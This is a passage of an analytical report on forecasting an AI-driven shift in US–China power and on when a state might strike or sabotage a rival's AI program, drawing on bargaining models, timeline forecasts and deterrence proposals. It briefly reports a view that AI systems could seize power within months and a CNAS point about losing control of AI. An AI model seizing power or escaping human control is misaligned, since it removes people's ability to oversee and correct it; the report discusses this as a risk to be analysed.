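| Israel and Iran, 2011–12 | Fairly high for immunity, low for a bomb | Low, but feared as existential | Sanctions, then a deal |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | Moderate; a few months to a year | Low, but feared as existential | Strikes |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2026 | Moderate; immunity "within months" | Low, but feared as existential | War |

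## How precise forecasts of an AI-driven power shift are

To forecast an AI-driven power shift, governments have to estimate when it will happen, how far ahead the leading country will be, and how much power that lead will bring. Forecasts about a nuclear program don't need the second estimate, but forecasts about AI do, because a rival only a few months behind may catch up before the lead matters. On current estimates the United States is ahead, which makes China the declining state, although an unexpected Chinese breakthrough would reverse the roles.

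Suppose a state thinks there is an even chance that AGI will arrive soon. If it does, there is an even chance that the rival will have a useful lead, which would shift power by 20 points. The average shift is 5 points, below the threshold of about 7 in the opening example, so the state does not attack. If it becomes certain that AGI is coming soon, the average doubles to 10 points and it attacks. But if it learns that a lead would shift power by only 5 points, no forecast of AGI's arrival date could make an attack worthwhile.

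### When the capability will arrive

The narrowest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) agreed in November that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a poll from that spring in which AI experts gave a median date of 2050 for a broader milestone, and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 2047.

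Contributors to a single volume can disagree almost as much. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), one author expects the crucial change by the end of 2027 and another thinks it is 15 to 30 years away.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
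| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |
| Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute | Most panelists agree that an affordable commercial system beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters in the same poll | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
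| Miles Brundage | Computers do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people | By the end of 2027 |
| Karl Mueller | AI does a broad range of complex tasks better than people and can improve itself | Not before the 2030s |
| Sarah Kreps | AI reasons, learns and plans on its own across many fields | In 15 to 30 years |

The definitions account for part of the disagreement. AI might replace AI researchers before it can replace lawyers or accountants. The panel's milestone also requires a system that is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as human labor, and convinces more than half of the panelists. A company could use a system this capable privately for a year without meeting the milestone.

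But the AI Futures forecasters and the expert panel really do disagree. The forecasters also expect AI to beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional, and they give this at least a 35 percent chance before 2028. The median expert on the panel gives the easier test only a 25 percent chance by 2039, even assuming that AI passes it this century. Since the experts put the chance of AI passing it this century at 80 percent, their overall forecast is roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

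The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the evidence that most influenced the AI Futures forecasters was available. That evidence came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It estimated that the American AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (about 2^0.8).

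METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which the same conversion turns into an AI contribution of about 1.2 to 2.4. The AI Futures forecasters used 1.2 as an estimate for May 2026, so at the low end AI's contribution would not have grown since then. Their narrow forecast therefore depends heavily on one very wide estimate.

They also tried simple extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, which gave a median of February 2027 when adjusted to match METR's estimate. These results fall within about a year and a half of one another, but at least two of the methods use information about the same company and so could share an error.

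Other observers' reactions to METR's estimate varied widely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems could seize power within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, and many others remained skeptical.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what those leaders promised within 6 months usually took 6 to 18.

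Some of the errors were very large. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

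Forecasters have also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75 percent. But they underestimated revenue, expecting the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

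Brundage expected AI to be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. The FrontierMath scores suggest he was too early about mathematics, though perhaps by less than a year.

The same forecasters have also moved their dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows three AI Futures researchers moving their dates later during 2025 and two of them moving theirs earlier in 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident".

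Three months later they revised their forecasts sharply. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of the acceleration they now believed was happening. Kokotajlo had thought AI able to replace the best researchers was equally likely to arrive before or after the end of 2028. A state that had planned to wait until late 2028 on that basis would have had to bring its plans forward by about a year. In the earlier example of a known closing date, a one-year error was enough to make waiting worse than striking at the start.

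Todd's results suggest that a government should expect AI to pass tests earlier than most experts predict. They give less reason to expect early effects on national power. Most forecasters badly underestimated AI's abilities but correctly predicted that it would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

### How far ahead one country will be

Published estimates disagree about the size of the American lead and about whether it is growing. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing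 AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, reported a record low of about 3 percent. That is higher than Stanford's April figure, so the two must measure the gap differently.

By early December the lead looked much larger. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported that no Chinese model remained in the top ten of a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 18 points, up from 4 in January.

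Part of this change came about because Artificial Analysis had revised its test to give more weight to unpublished questions and to complex tasks that a model carries out on its own, which exposed Chinese models' weaknesses. But new American models also widened the gap from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month. A forecast made in October could have been badly wrong by December.

Other researchers measure the lead in time. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach 9 months as Chinese developers struggled with export controls, immature domestic chips, and a crackdown on training on the output of American models.

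scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that a lag in months also depends on how researchers calculate it. Suppose an American model scores 100 in January, its successor scores 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind when compared with the weaker American model and three months behind when compared with the stronger one. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 105 in April, which makes the lag six months.

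The same lag can also give the leader a larger advantage when progress speeds up. If the American frontier gains 1 point a month, a rival seven months behind trails by 7 points, but at 2 points a month it trails by 14. The Chinese government could therefore be right to think it was losing ground even if its developers were no further behind in time.

These comparisons cover only released models, and a company may keep a better one for itself. Theft could erase much of the lead. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training an AI that surpasses human researchers, and perhaps the model itself. Open publication also reduces the lead. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best downloadable models trailed the best private ones by an average of four months.

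A country that copied the best model would still need computing power to run it. Huxiu cites an estimate that one leading American company, apparently OpenAI, has computing power equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If both companies ran the same model on all their chips, the American one could run at least 36 copies for every Chinese copy. The estimate covers only two companies, and other Chinese companies may have far more chips than DeepSeek. Even so, the United States could keep a large advantage in computing power after losing its advantage in models.

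### How much power a lead would bring

Some analysts expect AI to give whoever leads in it a decisive advantage. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon quotes one report as saying that AI "promises to revolutionize warfare even more fundamentally than nuclear weapons". Mueller's list of hoped-for capabilities includes unstoppable cyberattacks, a reliable defense against nuclear missiles, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate a rival's political system.

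Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why a declining state might attack, argues that AGI will not end nuclear vulnerability. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an invader's cities without first defeating the invader's army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 percent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. To escape this threat, a country would need either to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used or to stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

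Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make either possible. An attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried weapons and destroy them almost simultaneously, without having tested the whole operation. If the rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, it destroys all 200 only 13 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it still fails nearly one time in five.

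The rival could also make the attack harder with decoys, random movements, and command systems cut off from outside networks. A near-perfect missile defense would encourage the rival to deliver weapons in other ways, such as underwater drones or smuggling. Fearon concedes that this reasoning would fail if AGI could control the minds of a country's leaders. He considers that fanciful, and thinks nuclear weapons might not be among the biggest problems in such a world.

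Fearon's older bargaining model shows how nuclear retaliation can deter a preventive war. In the opening example, war cost the declining state 0.2 per period. If nuclear retaliation raises that cost above 0.5, the state never attacks, even if it expects to have nothing after the current period, because receiving the whole disputed benefit for one period is then worth more than a war. Nuclear weapons therefore limit both what the leader in AI can take from its rival and what the rival can gain by starting a war to stop it.

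Smaller but important shifts are still possible. Fearon accepts that AGI could improve the targeting of conventional missiles and help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons. A country with a large lead in cyber operations might also disable a rival's communications for a time. A rival's forces may be vulnerable while it builds countermeasures, and fear of a first strike could make a crisis more dangerous. He thinks a planned nuclear attack is unlikely, but calls this a guess.

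Leaders may also act on false beliefs. Mueller argues that their expectations of AGI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. A government that wrongly believed its nuclear weapons would soon be useless might see an enormous power shift where Fearon sees a small one.

Even outside the nuclear balance, a country has to turn AI into something useful. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American defense think tank CNAS, argues that the first country to build AGI would not automatically dominate the other. AGI would have to perform valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and in some areas a country might not be able to turn it into anything useful. CNAS thinks AGI could change the balance through economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, domestic politics, or a loss of control over the AI, which could leave the leader worse off than the country behind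 it.

Military use of AI will probably take time because even an idea for a better drone swarm, for example, still needs factories, tests, trained people and thousands of decisions. Fearon suspects the greatest military benefit may go to the country that best uses AGI to improve its defense industry, a task that depends on politics and organization as well as AI. Mueller expects countries to need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely into their economies and armed forces. Brundage, however, thinks competition will make such delays intolerable and that the strategic situation could change within weeks or months.

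### Whether the evidence will come in time

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends asking whether evidence about AI will arrive in time for policymakers to change course, and whether they can get it sooner. The answers differ for the date of the power shift, the lead in AI, and the power that lead brings.

Forecasts of when AI will be able to replace AI researchers are narrowing. If the AI Futures forecasters are right, the evidence should be fairly clear to the leading companies by the end of 2027. Foreign governments may find it harder to see. Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble monitoring progress precisely, and CNAS warns that AGI may emerge without a distinct or observable moment. Forecasters agree much less about when AI will be able to do most professional work. Serious forecasts still range from 2027 to the second half of the century.

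New measurements of which country leads in AI appear every few weeks, but they have not made the future lead much easier to predict. A government can learn which country has the best released model today without knowing which will have the best secret model next year, or whether someone will steal it. Computing power is probably easier to forecast, since chips and data centers take time to build and leave visible traces.

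Estimates of how much power a lead in AI would bring are not clearly narrowing. Fearon's argument is a reason to think the most extreme outcomes are less likely, but nobody can test how AGI would affect a war until someone has it. Much of the evidence may come years after AGI arrives, when armies have tried to use it.

Whether that is too late depends on when the window closes. In the strike example, a state that thought its rival had a 50 percent chance of rising did better to wait if it had more than a 40 percent chance of learning in time. If learning how much power AGI brings takes two years, the state does better to wait as long as the window has less than about a 37 percent chance of closing each year. If it takes five years, that limit falls to about 17 percent.

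If AGI translates into military power slowly, evidence about the shift arrives later, but the declining state also has more time before it becomes too weak to act, so the delay could strengthen or weaken the case for waiting. Waiting would be hardest to justify if the leader could quickly use AGI to protect its own program but AGI's wider effects on military power took years to appear.

Kreps and Brundage draw opposite conclusions from this uncertainty. Kreps thinks the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments will misjudge one another's abilities and intentions. She would prefer faster progress if rivals could observe it. Brundage fears that fast progress will leave too little time for the diplomacy and shared understanding that made the Cold War more stable. Faster progress would let governments learn sooner when AGI will arrive, but it could force them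 to decide before they knew how much power AGI would bring.

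## When would a state strike an AI program?

A state that trails in AI might attack to stop its rival from getting AGI first, and a state that already has AGI might attack to keep its rival from catching up. Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They reached the same conclusion in a retitled version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

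Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, quotes four variables behind the judgment of whether to strike: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands from a stronger rival as well as war. Burdette and Demelash expect the danger of a strike to be greatest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first.

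The table applies these variables to the strike example. The rival will certainly get AGI if nobody stops it. A strike lowers the attacker's payoff by 40 and carries some risk of nuclear war, which would lower it by another 1,000. Each entry is the highest risk of nuclear war at which striking is still the better choice.

| What the attacker expects from a rival with AGI | Strike always stops the program | Strike stops it half the time |
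|---|---|---|
| A loss of 100 | 6% | 1% |
| A 30 percent chance of losing 1,000 | 26% | 11% |
| A certain loss of 1,000 | 96% | 46% |

A small risk of nuclear war is enough to deter leaders who expect only a moderate loss, but leaders might accept enormous risks if they expect AGI to put them at the mercy of an enemy set on destroying them. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* places the United States in the first situation, arguing that nuclear deterrence keeps it secure and that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat.

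Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give further reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Without concrete evidence, leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction. An attack might also fail to eliminate the rival's program, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they think war would be much more likely if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. That fits the hypothesis that firm evidence makes a state more likely to strike, provided the state gets the evidence while a strike can still stop the process.

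By the logic of the earlier models, a state with AGI might be more willing to attack than one trying to prevent AGI. In the previous section, doubt about whether AGI would come soon kept the expected shift at 5 points, below the attack threshold of about 7. A state that already has AGI knows much more about what AGI can do. If it finds that its lead is worth 20 points and thinks its rival has an even chance of catching up, it expects to lose 10 points, so it attacks.

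However, a state with AGI might find that the technology brings less power than it hoped, or that it can keep its lead without fighting. If its rival has already stolen the model, an attack might come too late to preserve a monopoly.

### Uncertainty can restrain or provoke

Karl Mueller argues in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong. The same uncertainty could also discourage leaders from taking great risks, because they do not know how large or close the danger is. He does not say which effect would be stronger.

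Whether a state would strike depends partly on what its leaders are uncertain about. They have a reason to wait if they doubt that AGI will bring much power and expect to find out while they can still act, but a reason to strike now if they fear that the window for a strike could close at any time. In the example with an unknown closing date, the state waited only if the risk of the window closing was below about 12 percent a year.

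Current forecasts of AGI fall on both sides of that threshold. The expert panel in the previous section gave roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039, which comes to less than 2 percent a year. The AI Futures Project's forecasters gave at least a 35 percent chance before 2028, or about 30 percent over the next year. If leaders treated the arrival of AGI as the closing date, they would wait under the panel's forecast and strike under the AI Futures Project's.

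But a trailing state might still have time to respond after its rival builds AGI if, as Mueller expects, economies and armed forces take years to absorb the technology. Clark draws the same lesson from Burdette and Demelash's work. If AI spreads slowly, the trailing state is less likely to feel that it faces a permanent disadvantage.

As in the earlier examples, ambiguity can also discourage either striking or waiting, whichever it makes look worse. Waiting looks dangerous because nobody knows what life with a rival that has AGI would be like, and striking looks dangerous because nobody knows how a nuclear-armed rival would respond to an attack on its AI program. Leaders who focus on the worst case could come to opposite conclusions depending on which of these they fear more.

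Mueller expects deterrence to prevent most large wars over AI, as it has over other matters, because leaders tend to avoid knowingly taking great risks. He is more concerned about limited or hidden attacks, which may seem less costly and safer. Suppose sabotage costs 5 and has a one in five chance of stopping the rival's rise. It is worthwhile whenever the chance of the rise is above 25 percent, whereas a full strike costing 40 is worthwhile only above 40 percent.

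This calculation leaves out the risk of escalation. A 2 percent chance that the sabotage leads to a war with a loss of 1,000 raises the average loss from sabotage from 5 to 25. Sabotage would then never be worthwhile, because it would prevent an average loss of only 20 even against a rival that was sure to rise. Mueller therefore warns against hidden attacks on a serious adversary unless the attacker has prepared for exposure and escalation.

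### Would visible progress calm a rival?

In her chapter of a volume written with colleagues, Sarah Kreps attributes the danger of the ambiguous years before AGI to the "security dilemma" that Robert Jervis described. Each state arms for its own protection, but its rivals cannot tell that its aims are defensive, so they assume the worst and arm in turn.

A rival's progress is harder to judge in AI than it was in nuclear weapons, because governments could count missiles, while much of the progress in AI is hidden in data, software and private computing clusters. Kreps wants progress to be fast, and visible to rivals through published tests, computing power and disclosures about new models. She also hopes AGI could help governments forecast how a crisis would unfold and how their opponents would interpret a move.

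Kreps compares the period before AGI to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The comparison supports her claim about crises better than it supports a claim about preventive war, because the United States never attacked the Soviet nuclear program in those years. One reason may be that it expected the Soviet Union to get the bomb later than it did.

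Better information cannot solve the commitment problem. In Fearon's model, two governments can agree on how power will shift and still go to war over it. A trailing state can relax if visible progress shows that AGI will shift power only slightly, but if it learns that a large shift is close, it may attack when it would otherwise have waited.

Faster progress toward AGI has a similar drawback. Suppose uncertainty brings a 3 percent risk of war in each year before AGI. The total risk is about 37 percent over 15 years, the low end of Kreps's forecast, but only about 9 percent over three years. If faster progress also causes a sudden power shift that adds its own risk of war, the advantage disappears once that added risk reaches about 31 percent. In the opening example, the rival could buy peace when power shifted by 4 points per period but not when it shifted by 10 at once, so faster progress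 could leave a rival unable to buy peace.

Kreps also acknowledges that a state revealing its progress may fall behind one that hides it, and that China might see secrecy as an advantage. Developers can copy software, conceal it or disclose only part of it. She therefore recommends gradual, checkable steps instead of full openness, including tracking computing power and energy use. These measures would indicate a project's scale better than its owner's plans for the result.

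### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that states deter a dangerous race by threatening to sabotage any project meant to dominate other states. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that it is already the default, because great powers would not tolerate a rival's bid for superintelligence and could disrupt it. They want governments to stabilize this arrangement with clear steps of escalation, more transparency, inspections, and a way to tell destabilizing projects from acceptable ones.

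Under the hypothesis, a declining state with a private, exact forecast can wait until its last opportunity and then strike. The proposal instead relies on both sides knowing precisely what would trigger an attack, so that the leading state can stop just short of it and no attack need happen. This works only if the threshold is observable and both sides understand it in the same way.

In the earlier example from Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden arming, the rival refrained from arming only if the other state could detect the arming at least 75 percent of the time. If the rival's gain from arming were three times as large, the other state would have to detect it about 92 percent of the time. An AI company may earn money by building a more powerful model, so the net cost of crossing the threshold could be zero or less. In that case, no level of detection short of certainty would be enough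 to deter it.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney collects the arguments for and against the proposal, using an example in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He notes that an AI project has no definite point at which it becomes dangerous enough to attack. One candidate is when AI speeds up AI research, but that change is gradual. The United States could also enlarge its projects in small steps, none of which would give China a clear reason to act. This is similar to the earlier example of cumulative decline, where no single drop justified a war but the total did.

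Delaney also gives two replies. The first is that a vague threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would. The second is that a state could begin with mild measures and escalate slowly, which would show its rival where the limits were and leave time to negotiate.

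These replies work better if progress is gradual. According to Delaney, a very fast takeoff could surprise China, while in a very slow one the United States might never gain a decisive advantage. If the process took months or years, China would have time and reason to act. Even then, spying on American laboratories would show China what their models could do now, but it would be much harder to learn how those models would change the balance of power.

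Training a leading AI model takes a great deal of computing hardware, which is hard to move, but once the model exists, its owner can copy it to other places. An attack on hardware might therefore delay the next model without removing the current one, so the window for preventing a particular model closes when its training ends. The window could close sooner if developers spread training over many sites or protect it better. Delaney replies that computing power is still very centralized, and that dispersing or protecting it would take time and money.

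He counts sabotage as effective if it delays American AI development by at least six months. The value of that delay depends on how the trailing state uses it. Since Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, a six-month delay could nearly close the gap. But if the trailing state could not catch up, it would have to repeat the attack. In the example where each strike cost 40 and the threat had a 15 percent chance per year of disappearing, strikes that gained only half a year each would cost about 510 in total, five times the loss from letting the rival rise. Each strike would have to cost less than 8 to be worthwhile.

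Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China does expect this, he puts the chance of effective sabotage at 60 percent, and the chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war also at 60 percent. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent for the whole sequence. Lowering each estimate by 10 points reduces the total to 15 percent, and raising each by 10 points increases it to 39 percent.

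He doubts that China would act, partly because it would fear retaliation and be confident that it could follow closely behind the United States. Many influential people in China also doubt that the current approach to AI will lead to superintelligence. That doubt could keep the peace for now, but China could also notice the danger late as a result, with little time for gradual escalation.

Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks a system of mutual threats is itself too dangerous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a bid for dominance as the greatest danger to stability, but Mazarr objects to relying on threats of preventive war to control it.

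### Tracking a rival and rehearsing a decision

The United States would be the declining state if China made an unexpected breakthrough. In the August 2026 CNAS report, Jacob Stokes recommends that the government find a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading AI systems. He also wants officials to hold an exercise on the circumstances in which they might act to prevent a Chinese AGI and how they might do it.

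The summary of Stokes's report recommends rehearsing a decision about intervention, not carrying out an attack, but newspapers presented the report as a call to consider bombing. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), which relies on a South China Morning Post article, describes preparations that could extend to attacks on Chinese data centers. Stokes does discuss sabotage by a state that has fallen behind, and Wilkins quotes him as thinking that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He has also said that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the United States and China.

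Tracking makes it more likely that the government learns in time how close China is, while rehearsal lets it decide faster and so wait longer. In the example where the window closed in the fifth year, a state that needed an extra year to decide and prepare would have to commit a year earlier, which would raise its average loss from 21 to 25.

Chips and data centers help estimate when a Chinese AGI might arrive, and tests measure what it can do, but neither would show how much it would shift the balance of power, which is the largest gap in current forecasts. If AGI arrives without an observable moment, the government would also be tracking progress toward a date that nobody could identify.

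A rehearsal could also alarm China. In 2012 the Americans watched Israel prepare for an attack on Iran but could not tell whether Israel meant to carry it out. If China learned of an exercise about stopping its AI program, it might hide the program or hurry to finish it. Stokes also recommends diplomatic channels that cover AGI, which could help reduce this risk. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and their governments agreed to set up a channel for further talks.

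### What a waiting state can do instead

A state that decides not to attack can try to make its rival's rise less harmful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States do this by making its AI industry better able to survive an attack and by developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course it takes, and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

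This is a hedge in the sense used earlier, and it suits a vague forecast because the state does not have to guess when the rival will rise. A state that can counter a rival's new weapons loses less if the rival rises, so it has less reason to attack. A more resilient AI industry also makes a rival's attack less likely to succeed. Burdette and Demelash likewise recommend dispersed and well-protected data centers with spare capacity, so that progress toward AGI does not rely on a few vulnerable sites.

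But resilience takes time to build, and a rival may see the construction as setting a closing date for an attack. Israel made this argument about Iran's tunnels in 2011 and again in 2026. As in the earlier case of two closing dates, the trailing state might tolerate either the risk that the leader will get AGI or the risk that the leader's program will become too well protected to attack, but the two together could lead it to strike immediately. Protecting new sites from the start, before a rival is seriously considering an attack, should be safer than announcing a date by which the old ones will be secure.

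Resilience also conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which works only if AI projects remain vulnerable. Mueller notes in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues that a state cannot maximize both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures its rival. Protection requires money and reduces efficiency from the start, and it may achieve little if an attacker can target a remaining weak point. Private companies control most of the American AI industry and may resist the expense and the loss of efficiency.

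A trailing state can also plan to copy the leader. Mueller thinks China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, because it expects to make better use of the technology. China would then have good reason to spy on American laboratories but little reason to attack them, since that could destroy what it hoped to copy. Stokes wants the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first.

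A state may be able to copy its rival's AGI instead of striking, even if copying is far from certain to work. Suppose that a state which copies the AGI in time loses 20 from the rival's rise instead of 100. If the rival has a 50 percent chance of rising and the state will learn nothing more, it should wait if its chance of copying successfully is above 25 percent. If the rise is certain, its chance of copying successfully has to be above 75 percent. A Chinese copy might still be worth much less than the original, because China has less computing power to run it.

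The possibility of copying reassures the state that is behind but threatens the one that is ahead. The threat to the leader matters because Burdette and Demelash consider an attack more likely when a state has a monopoly to protect. A leader that expected a theft within months would face a high closing risk. Better security would reduce that risk, but it would also make its rival less confident of catching up by copying.

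### Restraint by the leader

The leader can reduce its rival's fear by convincing the rival that it will not abuse its power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to do so easily. They call such a threat "trampling". They argue that if a preventive war would badly harm Americans, reducing the chance of one is in Americans' own interest, whether or not the United States cares about its adversaries' welfare.

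This is an attempt to solve Fearon's commitment problem, and AI makes that problem harder in two ways. First, a promise that binds the United States today may not bind it once it is much more powerful. A financial penalty that seems enormous now, for example, could be trivial after an economic boom. Patell and Guest call this the "power shift problem". Second, the country's intentions may change, either because new leaders take office or because so much power makes the existing ones more aggressive. They call this the "type shift problem".

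Public promises illustrate both problems. A president who broke a promise would normally lose some trust at home and abroad. But American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish it seriously. An aggressive government could therefore make the promise, wait until it was strong enough and then break it.

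Patell and Guest also consider measures that would make trampling impossible or much harder. The United States could instruct its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, or change the rules on who may use them and for what. More speculative measures depend on technology that does not exist yet. Delaney doubts that the United States would agree to such tight constraints.

Restraint does not have to be perfectly credible to prevent an attack if the rival is uncertain. Suppose a Chinese leader thinks there is a 60 percent chance that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it against China. The chance of disaster is then 12 percent. If the leader rates the harm from the disaster at 1,000 and the harm from attacking, including the risk of escalation, at 100,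 China attacks when the chance of disaster is above 10 percent. Lowering the third estimate from 40 to 30 percent reduces the chance of disaster to 9 percent, and China waits.

If China became certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the United States would have to reduce that same fear from 40 percent to below 10. A sharper forecast of American capabilities would therefore make reassurance much harder. Patell and Guest add that if a rival expects to catch up eventually, the restraint has to last only until then.

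Restraint also has to cover private companies, or at least other countries have to believe that it does. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers treated the Go-playing program AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. A promise by the American government might reassure nobody if its rivals thought the companies could act on their own or suspected that the government secretly directed them.

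### Would better forecasts hasten a strike?

Clark describes a dilemma for people who advise governments on AI: leaders who do not understand how powerful AI could become will be poorly prepared for it, but those who do may be more likely to attack. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI when its rival feels insecure. He accepts that the American government has little control over this, because companies and individuals have strong reasons to make large claims to attract investment.

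A publisher who already has a forecast knows whether it is more or less alarming, unlike the state in an earlier section, which had to order a sharper forecast without knowing what it would show. Suppose experts put the chance of a rival's dangerous rise at 70 percent and a government puts it at 20 percent. Publishing the experts' forecast will make that government more fearful, if it has any effect. At 20 percent, the government holds back even if it never expects to learn more. At 70 percent, with a 60 percent chance of learning in time, the expected loss is 41 from waiting and 40 from striking now, so it strikes.

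Better monitoring can offset this. If the chance of learning in time rises from 60 to 80 percent, the expected loss from waiting falls to 38, and the same government waits. But monitoring mainly postpones the decision. If the government later learns that the rise is coming, it strikes, as the patient observer did in Bas and Coe's model. To prevent the strike altogether, the two sides need a deal, and monitoring has to be good enough to catch cheating. In the nuclear example, that required at least a 54 percent chance of detection per period. For AI, inspectors would also have to tell forbidden work from ordinary commercial development.

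The effect also depends on what the forecast covers. A reliable forecast that AGI is at least three years away would delay an attack by leaders who feared it could arrive at any moment. The same forecast could alarm leaders who had assumed AGI was decades off. Evidence that AI was spreading slowly through armies and economies would calm leaders more consistently, because it would lower the expected shift in power and give the trailing state more time. Evidence of an intelligence explosion would raise the expected shift and give that state less time.

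In RAND's exercises, Predd and colleagues found that players who expected a lasting first-mover advantage took riskier responses more seriously, even though all the players had the same date. Publishing a more exact date would do little to settle their disagreement about the size of the advantage, and leaders who already expect it to be decisive could learn from that date how soon they have to act.

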